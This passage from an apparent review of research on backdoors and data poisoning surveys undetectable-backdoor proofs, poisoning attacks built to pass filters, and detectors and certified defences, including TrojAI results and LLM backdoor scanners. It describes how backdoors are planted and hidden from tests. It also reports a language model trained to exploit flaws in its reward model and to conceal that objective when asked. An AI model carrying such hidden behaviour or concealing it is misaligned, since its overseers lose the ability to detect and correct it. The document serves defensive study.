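A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z. This does not let the attacker choose the output, as the bank's dishonest supplier could. It lets the attacker produce a different input that the network treats as nearly identical, which might, for example, cause a false match.

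The total variation distance between honest and altered networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. This bound approaches zero only when the first layer compresses its input heavily, so that m is much smaller than n. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on small images of clothing with n = 784 and m = 256, for which √(m/n) is 0.57. They leave the exact distance for particular sizes to later work.

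One simple test adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, because forcing Az towards zero makes the total slightly smaller. For an unaltered layer of this size, the total averages 200,704, with a standard deviation of about 634, and the backdoor lowers it by about 256. If a network were equally likely to be unaltered or backdoored, the test would be right about 58% of the time, which is poor for a detector but a non-negligible advantage over guessing.

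The secret vector can give the attacker a very large advantage. In a trial with n = 100 and m = 10, the vector made the length of Az about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms without the secret reduced the length only to 0.03. The statistical proof does not cover a gap this large. Bogdanov and colleagues think that such backdoors may still escape every efficient test, but they have not proved it.

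Better tools for reading neural networks would not solve this problem. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain pairs of inputs with nearly the same output, but nobody can find those pairs efficiently if standard assumptions about lattice problems hold. The attacker can find them in a tampered network by using a secret vector that produces them. That knowledge is not in the model, so the obstacle is mainly secrecy about how the trainer chose the random numbers, rather than the model's illegibility.

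### Why these proofs do not cover poisoned data

The four constructions give the attacker different powers, but none of them works by adding training examples.

| Construction | Testers it defeats | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Efficient testers limited to queries | The finished classifier |
| Random features | Efficient testers with every parameter | Random numbers in the first layer |
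| Obfuscation | Efficient testers with every parameter | The model before obfuscation |
| Secret vector z | All testers, up to a small advantage | Random numbers in the first layer |

The two attacks on random numbers show the gap most clearly, because both place the backdoor in a layer that training never changes, where no set of training examples could put it. To plant a signature check through data, a poisoner would need examples from which the model learns, in ordinary training, to verify signatures, which is far harder than learning to recognise a phrase.

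*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that if a backdoor enters only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with similar examples could learn its trigger rule despite obfuscation. The attacker in this setting does not choose the model's function directly. The training procedure has to learn the rule, so the rule must be one that an efficient procedure can learn, and the defender could run such a procedure too. The argument shows only what is possible in principle, and it requires representative examples of the trigger, which someone who has only the parameters may lack.

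Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoning could meet their white-box definition. They wrote that such strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", citing defences that look for statistical traces of poison. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) similarly reports that none of the earlier poisoning attacks it reviews comes with a formal guarantee against all efficient tests, and that recent work shows poison can leave separable traces in a network's internal representations. Its own backdoor, like the others, requires the attacker to change the parameters.

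The proofs rule out a universal test that a customer could use to certify a model from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors. If a developer runs its own training code with its own random numbers and only the data are suspect, it faces only backdoors that its training procedure can learn from examples. The proofs leave open whether a test could find all of those, and experiments are needed to determine how well practical detectors work.

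### Planted features and natural ones

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) identify a different obstacle, which does apply to poisoned data. They argue that a trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. To illustrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet. Each poisoned picture was a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat, yet adding a hat to a picture of something else shifted the trained classifier's predictions towards "cat".

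An attacker may not need to change the data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which antlers pushed CIFAR-10 models towards "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a small patch that works like a trigger in a standard image network trained on clean data. Such a patch can be as useful to an attacker as a trigger planted by poisoning.

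Every defence therefore has to assume something, and an attacker can try to violate the assumption. Some defences assume that poisoned examples look unusual in the network's internal representation, but attackers have designed poison that blends in. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Some assume that poisoned examples conflict with clean ones, which correctly labelled poison can avoid. Others assume that features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because accuracy often depends on features that occur in only a few examples.

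They propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature when k other training examples contain it. A strong feature is therefore one that the model learns quickly from each additional example. To illustrate the measure, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detection method uses a cheaper approximation to find and remove the examples that carry the strongest feature.

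Khaddaj and colleagues defend the assumption that the trigger is stronger than any natural feature by pointing out that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger. This defense is reasonable if the aim is to remove whatever an attacker could exploit most easily, but it is less reassuring if the aim is to catch a poisoner, who may be content with a weaker trigger.

Their argument would hold even if everyone could read the model. A reader might find a rule that hats indicate cats without being able to tell whether an attacker planted it or the model learned it from ordinary photos of cats in hats. Being able to read the model would still be useful, because the developer could remove the rule in either case. But to find out where the rule came from, the developer would need to examine the data and its sources.

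### Checking one input at a time

A defender may not need to decide whether the whole model is sound. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who only has to decide whether the input that has just arrived is a trigger. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
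2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender has all the parameters and knows the input distribution. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases look alike.

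If computing time is unlimited, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class, the measure of richness that also appeared in Manoj and Blum's analysis. The defender trains new models on small random samples labelled by the suspect model, and rejects the new input if most of them label it differently from the suspect model. This works because, when a backdoor affects very few inputs, most of the samples will contain none of them.

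For example, suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. Each sample of about 200,000 inputs would then have at most a 20% chance of containing an affected one. The bound in Christiano and colleagues' proof implies that the defender would be right at least 98.5% of the time.

Finding the best models for the vote can take far too long in general. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size. In that proof, f is an obfuscated function whose outputs look random, and the attacker reverses its answer on x*. The defender cannot tell that this answer is wrong, because the obfuscated program contains no usable information about the original one.

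For decision trees, the defence rejects very few ordinary inputs if all inputs are equally likely. A backdoor that affects very few inputs requires a long chain of questions in either the original tree or the altered one. If it affects fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), the trigger must pass through at least 20 questions in one of the two trees. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than 0.1% of ordinary inputs pass through that many questions, so the defender can reject every input that does.

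This defence uses the visible structure of the tree, which is some evidence that legibility helps. But the general voting method needs only the suspect model's answers, and it applies to any efficiently learnable class, whether or not people can read the models in it.

A poisoner usually chooses a trigger that ordinary inputs never contain, so the theorem may not apply. In the umbrella example the voting method should still work, because new models trained on ordinary reviews, with a penalty on large weights, would give the phrase a weight of zero. Their outputs would then differ from the poisoned model's when a review contains the phrase.

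### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper also includes a defence that does not require detecting the backdoor. It averages the model's outputs over many copies of an input, each slightly altered by noise, which cancels any backdoor that relies on a change smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that relies on a larger change, and one who targets a particular input can corrupt the model's answers on everything near it.

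*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that avoids querying the model at or near the suspect input. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45 without asking the program for 37 + 45, where an attacker might have planted a false answer, the defender picks a random number, say 20, and asks for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. The defender then asks for the sum of the results, 57 + 25, which is 82. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

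The same idea works for a linear relationship, where f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u) for any u. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of it for tasks in which the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. For some simpler yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, they can produce an entire clean model. The defender needs only the suspect model's answers, so the method works even if the model is illegible, and it works even on backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

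The method requires the defender to know that the true answers follow a simple pattern, which is a strong assumption about the task. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day help with real models. Nobody has identified a pattern of the required kind for the text that language models learn from.

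The random queries must also look like ordinary inputs, which excludes the umbrella backdoor because its trigger appears in no ordinary review. The poisoned review classifier is exactly linear, so f(x + u) − f(u) equals f(x), including the 1.92 points that the trigger phrase adds.

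## Tests of methods that look inside trained models

To measure how well practical detectors work, researchers plant backdoors themselves and run the detectors on the results. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes detectors that identify corrupted training examples from detectors that flag a corrupted model. Identifying examples requires the training data, which usually only the developer has, so a customer who downloads a finished model can usually check only the model.

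### Sorting training examples by their internal representations

A network trained on poisoned data can help to find the poison. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For every training image in a class, record the internal representation φ(x) at a late layer, and subtract the class average.
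3. Find the direction v in which these centred representations vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((φ(x) − average) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, repeat for the other classes, and train a new network on what remains.

The network can't predict the false labels without the trigger, so training tends to make the trigger prominent in the representation. If this moves the poisoned images far enough from the clean ones, the direction of greatest variation runs from one group towards the other.

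They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 falsely labelled images, each with a small mark, to a class of 5,000. In most runs the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst run they report, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% measured for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

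The testers gave the method an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and it removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250 and ten classes, it discards 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean. That loss may be acceptable if the resulting model is clean. But the method discards just as many images when there is no poison, so a developer can't use it to tell whether an attack took place.

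Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups can be separated if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the μ's are the groups' average representations, σ² is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poison fraction within the class. At 5% poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 0.4%, or 20 images in a class of 5,000, the distance is about 39σ. For 250 documents among 155 million, treated as one class, it is about 1,900σ. The method may work with less separation than the proof requires, but these figures suggest that it will struggle with the small poison fractions that are enough to backdoor a language model.

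Later tests had mixed results. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The testers gave the detector the class that contained the 100 poisoned images and let it flag 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images in most of the tests and about half in one. The clean and poisoned images had similar representations, which made them hard to separate. Fixed triggers in program code seem easier to detect. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) cites earlier work with high detection rates in simple code models, and describes a version of the method that checks several directions instead of one.

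Activation clustering, introduced by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), relies on the same separation. The method records the last hidden layer's output for each training example, reduces it to a few numbers, and divides each class into two clusters. A clean class tends to split into clusters of similar size, and a poisoned class into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. In the paper's tests on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the clusters matched the planted poison almost perfectly. But the algorithm always produces two clusters, and when only a few examples are poisoned, the best split may not separate them from the clean ones.

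Tran and colleagues also applied their method directly to the pixels, and it failed to find the poison, so the trained network provided information that this algorithm could not get from the data alone. As with feature collision, the software only needed to compute φ(x), and nobody had to be able to interpret the network. However, a developer without access to the training examples could not have used the method, because it works by sorting them.

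### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, checks a finished image classifier without its training data. For each class t, it looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign any image to that class. The change consists of a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. The search minimises

average of ℓ(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + λ · |m|

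over a set of clean images x. The first term rewards changes that produce the label t, and the second penalises large masks. If someone has planted a small patch that sends every image to one class, that class should need a much smaller mask than the others.

The method scores each mask by how far its size is from the median, in units based on the typical deviation, and flags a model if an unusually small mask scores above 2. In the original tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and the clean models scored below 2. The inspector had the model's parameters and some clean images, which *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes as the usual access for checking a finished model. The inspector did not know the trigger or its target class, but the method assumes a small trigger that works on images from any class.

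This search was hard to extend to other models. Object detectors, for example, label many regions of an image at once, which gives the search many more possibilities to cover. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours to check one object detector in a competition that allowed ten minutes. A newer scanner, ODSCAN, cut this to a few hundred seconds by focusing on the most promising regions.

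Natural triggers in clean models can also cause false alarms. One TrojAI team improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% by checking whether a suspected trigger merely reproduced ordinary differences between two classes. In object detection, natural patches could succeed more than half the time, and reconstructed versions of planted triggers often succeeded only 50–70% of the time, so success rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

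### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI was a multi-year programme of IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They gave the competing teams some labelled examples of clean and poisoned models and kept other models hidden at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The teams submitted software that had to score each hidden model without human help. The labelled examples showed the teams roughly what to look for, but later rounds provided fewer of them, sometimes only one clean model and one poisoned one.

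The table gives the best results that Reese and colleagues list for trigger-search methods in six of the rounds. The score, AUC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen poisoned model above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Date | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
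| Object detection | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Navigation by a simulated agent | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Detection of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold the user chooses, so an AUC does not determine it. ODSCAN's reported accuracy averaged 94% on 594 models, about half of them poisoned. Suppose it misses 6% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 6% of clean ones. If one in a thousand downloaded models is poisoned, ODSCAN will produce about 64 false alarms for each poisoned model it finds. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a problem throughout the programme.

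Other teams analysed the parameters without running the model on any inputs. They calculated statistics such as averages and eigenvalues for each layer, then trained a classifier on these statistics to tell clean models from poisoned ones. This was fast and worked well on small models when the teams had enough examples of both kinds, but much less well on large ones. Detection was easier when the inspector also had the clean model that the poisoned one was made from, because subtracting one set of parameters from the other shows what changed.

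The perfect score for language models is based on only 12 hidden models. If six were clean, a detector that wrongly flags a third of all clean models would still have about a 9% chance of clearing all six. The evaluators had also selected backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they tested the four perfect-scoring detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case was close to guessing. Weak backdoors had less effect on detectors for an earlier question-answering task, typically lowering their AUC by less than 0.05.

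One of the perfect scores came from BAIT, which searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. When a backdoor trains a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word becomes a strong predictor of the next, even in a prompt without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and looks for one that the model continues with unusual confidence. In tests by its developers on 125 models, it had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five search methods adapted from other work. Three of the models were closed OpenAI models that the developers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, so BAIT does not need access to a model's parameters. It might miss a backdoor that inserts a different security flaw into each program, because it depends on a repeated response.

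These detectors produce scores that people can use without understanding the model. A 2024 competition tested human understanding more directly. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image network, told the competitors about 12 of them, and asked for pictures that would help people recognise the triggers. One hundred people then tried to pick each trigger from eight options. The second-placed entry, FEUD, searched for a trigger and used image-generating software to make the result look more natural. With its pictures, 92% of people recognised a clownfish trigger and 82% a smiley face, but only 5% recognised wood grain and 3% an apple. The average over the 12 known triggers was 45%, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing, but more than half the answers were still wrong even though the correct trigger was among the options.

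### Probes inside language models

A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations and uses it to predict something about the current prompt or response. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on models that it had trained to write insecure code or insult the user when a trigger appeared. The researchers derived the weights from the difference in the model's activations between pairs of simple statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the assistant was doing something dangerous.

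The pairs contained no information about the triggers or the planted behaviours, yet the probes distinguished prompts that would set off the behaviour from those that would not, with an AUC above 99%. They worked across several base models and kinds of trigger. The researchers had full access to the activations and already knew that the models were backdoored, so they could check the probes' answers. Deploying such a probe would still require choosing a threshold, and the AUC alone does not show how many ordinary prompts the probe would block. The probe can also detect a backdoor only when a prompt triggers it, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for checking one before release.

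The TrojAI evaluators trained similar probes with examples of the actual triggers, which makes detection easier. Across 40 language models, some with several backdoors, the median AUC was 0.993 and the mean 0.935. These figures are somewhat inflated because the evaluators chose the best layer for each backdoor after seeing the test results. AUC depended mainly on where the poisoned examples placed the planted response. It averaged 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text.

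A probe for harmfulness could fail exactly when an attacker triggers a backdoor that disables a model's refusals. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of it resemble that of a harmless request. It also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the harmful behaviour. A scanner might therefore succeed without finding the exact trigger, although Souly and colleagues' German-switching backdoor did not respond to a similar-looking phrase.

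Sparse autoencoders are meant to make activations easier to interpret. They break each activation down into a few active features from a large learned set, and researchers try to identify what each feature represents. The TrojAI evaluators used one to look for a feature linked to the known trigger word "playfully". The poisoned model differed from a clean one, but similar differences appeared on ordinary text, so the evaluators could not conclude that the autoencoder had found the backdoor.

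*LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Its features separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. The researchers used the known triggers to select these features, so the result shows that the tool can analyse a known backdoor, but not that it can find an unknown one. Some features that detected the trigger did not affect the response. Switching off others suppressed the change of language, which suggests that understanding the parameters can help to repair a poisoned model.

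Repair without such knowledge is less reliable. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of attack success it removed by the share of general ability the model kept, so a perfect repair would score 1. The best entry on a late-2024 leaderboard for language models scored 0.52.

### Scanning and auditing language models for unknown behaviour

In early 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Language models tend to memorise some of their training data, so the scanner makes a model generate text that may repeat parts of the poisoned examples. It then looks for recurring strings in this text, tries them as triggers, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one.

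To use the scanner, an inspector needs the model's parameters but not the training data or any knowledge of the trigger or planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. The scanner mainly targets fixed triggers and, according to the paper, may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

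A later test shows how this could happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor triggered by prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers had the poisoned model generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated the behaviour. When they ranked the texts by their own measure of suspicious internal changes, it came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. They tested only the scanner's first step, but the later steps can't find a trigger that never appears in the generated text. An obsessive tone also has no fixed wording that would recur across the texts.

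*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), involved human investigators. The researchers trained a model on invented documents describing flaws in the reward model, a program that scores answers during training. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. Afterwards, the model tended to do whatever it had learned the reward model would favour, including things described only in the documents, and it did not disclose this tendency when asked.

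Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the parameters and the training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and carefully chosen questions. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective. Because that team lacked both the parameters and the training data, the result cannot show which mattered more. The exercise also included no clean model, so it provides no false-alarm rate. The teams knew they were looking for something worrying, which someone inspecting a downloaded model would not know.

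### How explanations can help an attacker

The clean-label poison for malware classifiers mentioned in the first section comes from *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2021), by Severi, Meyer and colleagues. They used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score for one input among that input's features. For example, if a file's maliciousness score is 3 points above average, SHAP might attribute +5 points to an unusual file size and −2 to a familiar software library.

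An attacker can combine such explanations for many files to see which features most influence the classifier and which values shift its output towards "harmless". The attacker chooses a few of these values as the trigger, gives them to harmless files, and submits the files to a shared threat-intelligence service, where antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. A classifier trained on these files learns to associate the combination with harmless files, and can then classify malware with the same values as harmless.

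The attacked classifiers ranged from neural networks to a linear model. The attacker did not need the developer's model, because explanations of a surrogate model could also guide the attacker's choices. For a linear model, SHAP's explanation is each weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average, so anyone who can read the weights already has much of this guidance. Legibility therefore made the attack easier to plan in this case, though many attacks on images and text succeed without any explanation of the target model.

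Researchers have also designed attacks that reduce the performance of particular detectors.

### What access to parameters adds

Tran and colleagues provide the best evidence that a trained model can help someone who already has the training data detect poison. They applied the same statistical method to the same images, and it detected the poison in the network's representations but not in the raw pixels. However, they tested only one method this way, on falsely labelled images marked with a single pixel or a small shape. A better filter might have found the same images without using the trained model.

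Someone without the training data can partly make up for it by examining the model's parameters. The Microsoft scanner is meant to recover pieces of poisoned examples that a developer with the data could open directly. A developer with 155 million documents would still need to know which ones to open, and a candidate trigger from the scanner would help find them. Searching the data for that string would show which documents contain it and where they came from, which can't be learned from the parameters.

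Inspectors may not need a model's parameters if its outputs contain enough information. BAIT used only the probabilities of possible next tokens and outperformed methods that use the parameters to guide their search. This advantage depends on knowing what kind of behaviour to look for. A program can recognise a planted fixed sentence because it is unusually predictable, but if the planted behaviour is a broad objective, as in the exercise by Marks and colleagues, investigators first have to work out what would count as evidence. In that exercise, the invented documents in the training data described the behaviour in plain English.

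## Tests of defences for a party that holds all the data

In that exercise, three teams could search the training data because one party had gathered and kept it. A central trainer has this advantage at every stage. Before training, it can record where each example came from, reject files that have changed since someone vouched for them, filter out suspicious examples and remove duplicates. If a fault appears later, the trainer can trace it to the examples responsible, delete them and retrain.

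A trainer can check whether a file has changed by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with one computed earlier. Changing a single byte changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. If the publisher of a list of image links also publishes a hash of each image, the trainer can detect when an attacker has bought one of the listed domains and swapped the images. The check also rejects images that a website has resized for harmless reasons, and it can't detect poison that was already present when the publisher computed the hash.

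Removing duplicates works against poisoned examples that are copies of one another. The dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes all contained the same words, so keeping one copy of each message would have reduced 101 of them to one. The same method would have kept all 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, because each had different random tokens. But if an attacker published such documents on one website, a trainer who found one of them could use a record of sources to remove the rest.

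### Filtering out unusual examples

Poison that resembles clean data should have little effect on a model, so an attacker has reason to make it different, and a filter can look for the difference. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage poison could still do despite such a filter. One of their filters discards examples too far from the centre of their class, and another measures that distance only along the line joining the centres of the two classes.

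Let F be the set of examples that the filter accepts, and let ε be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. For any parameters θ, define

U(θ) = average clean loss at θ + ε · (largest loss at θ of any example in F)

Training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so this total can't exceed U(θ) for any θ. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean data can't exceed U(θ) either. Every θ therefore gives an upper limit on the damage from any poison that passes the filter. To find a low limit, the method repeatedly finds the worst example the filter would accept and adjusts θ to reduce the loss on it. These examples form an actual attack, which shows how close the limit is to the worst damage possible.

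"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" first assumes an ideal filter that knows the true centre of each class. On two image collections, handwritten 1s and 7s and photographs of dogs and fish, no attack it tried pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, however, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The paper attributes this to the reviews' many irrelevant features, which give an attacker more room to place poison that the filter accepts.

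A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison. With up to 5% poison, the researchers could still certify both image classifiers. With 30%, the poison moved the estimated centres so far that the error on the digits reached 40%.

These limits are approximate because they assume that errors on training and test data are similar and that the filter removes no important clean examples. They also cover only average error, so a model could contain a backdoor and still stay well within them. All the classifiers here are linear, so the differences in resistance come from the data, as in Suya and colleagues' work.

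### Poison designed to pass the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common filters against attackers who knew about them. Two were the distance filters just described. The others discard examples that a preliminary model fits badly, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples that don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data. The older attacks the researchers tried all failed against these filters, but their own attacks, with 3% poison, raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

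Part of the method is to place many poisoned examples very close together, so that a filter that looks for isolated examples accepts them. For a linear classifier with two classes, two distinct poisoned examples, repeated many times, can do as much damage as a more varied set. Removing exact duplicates would probably weaken this version of the attack, though an attacker could vary each copy slightly.

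An attacker can also start by choosing the damaged model they want. They look for "decoy" parameters that give a high error on test data but a low loss on the training data, then compute poison that leads the training program to those parameters. The resulting model fits the poison well, so a filter that discards badly fitted examples does not remove it. A penalty on large weights, which weakened the umbrella backdoor, can make this attack more damaging because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned examples.

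These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, so keeping these secret might give a real system some protection. Koh and colleagues considered data sets too large for anyone to read, so in a smaller one a person might notice poison that the software accepted. But the experiment shows that a filter's success against existing attacks proves little about how it will do against new ones.

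Filters also did poorly against subtle poison in images. In a test reported in *Witches' Brew*, an outlier filter discarded 500 images, of which 248 were poisoned. Discarding 500 at random would have removed about 200 poisoned images.

### Comparing data with verified examples

A trainer who already knows that some examples are poisoned can look for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, do this with 22 verified images from CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. They first train a network on a separate collection of photographs to place similar images close together. Each unverified image then gets the score

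score(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and the weight wⱼ grows exponentially with the similarity between x and image j. An image equally similar to all 22 scores 2/22, or about 0.09. The trainer removes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three clean-label attacks without triggers, including feature collision and gradient matching, with 500 poisoned images each. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and reduced the attack success rate from as high as 100% to between 0% and 5%. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, of which between a third and a half were clean. Against gradient matching, the competing method EPIC left success rates of 5–10% and discarded more than 19,000 images.

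SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, whose success rates fell from about 90–94% to between 13% and 46%. On the larger Tiny ImageNet dataset, it detected only half of the poisoned examples, but this still reduced one attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

The method depends heavily on those 22 images. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images of this kind, so finding the first two poisoned images may require a forensic investigation or an attack that has already been discovered. They did not test what happens if a poisoned image gets into the clean part of the verified set. They also did not test SAGE against an attacker who knew about it, though they suggest that such an attacker could make the poisoned images less like one another.

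The annotators' result also matters for the question of unseen data, because examining data for clean-label poison helps only if the examination measures something that reveals the poison. SAGE's comparisons mostly did this, but the annotators' inspection did not.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how much any example can influence the final answer, so it does not have to recognise poison as filters do. The trainer uses a hash of each example to assign it to one of k parts, trains a separate model on each part, and lets the k models vote on every input. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding one poisoned example changes one part, one model and at most one vote on each input.

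Suppose there are 1,000 parts, 620 models vote "stop sign", 180 vote "speed limit" and the rest are divided among other labels. Each poisoned example can at best turn one "stop sign" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 219 poisoned examples the vote is still 401 to 399. The attacker needs 220 to force a tie, or 221 if the rule for ties favours "stop sign". In general, the number of added or deleted examples that an answer is certain to withstand is

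(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down, with a correction of one vote for ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

The proof holds even if the attacker fully controls every model whose part of the training data contains poison. It makes no assumption about the data or the type of model, so it applies to deep networks that nobody can interpret. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't already work on models trained on clean data.

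Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Parts | Accuracy on clean data | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
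| German traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

Digits are easy enough to learn from 50 examples that splitting the data reduces accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network reaches about 95% accuracy, a developer would have to give up about 25 percentage points for a guarantee against nine changes to the training data. Yang and colleagues' backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 used 20 poisoned images, more than that guarantee would cover.

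The defence loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. In that case, Levine and Feizi let all the models share features learned from the whole collection without its labels, and divide only the labels among the models. With the labels split into 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0%, and 392 false labels could not change the predictions for half the images.

The guarantee probably understates how much poisoning the models can withstand. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, note that one poisoned example rarely gives an attacker complete control of a model. They obtain larger guarantees by calculating how many changes each model can withstand. In their tests, they could guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of predictions when 1% of the training set was corrupted.

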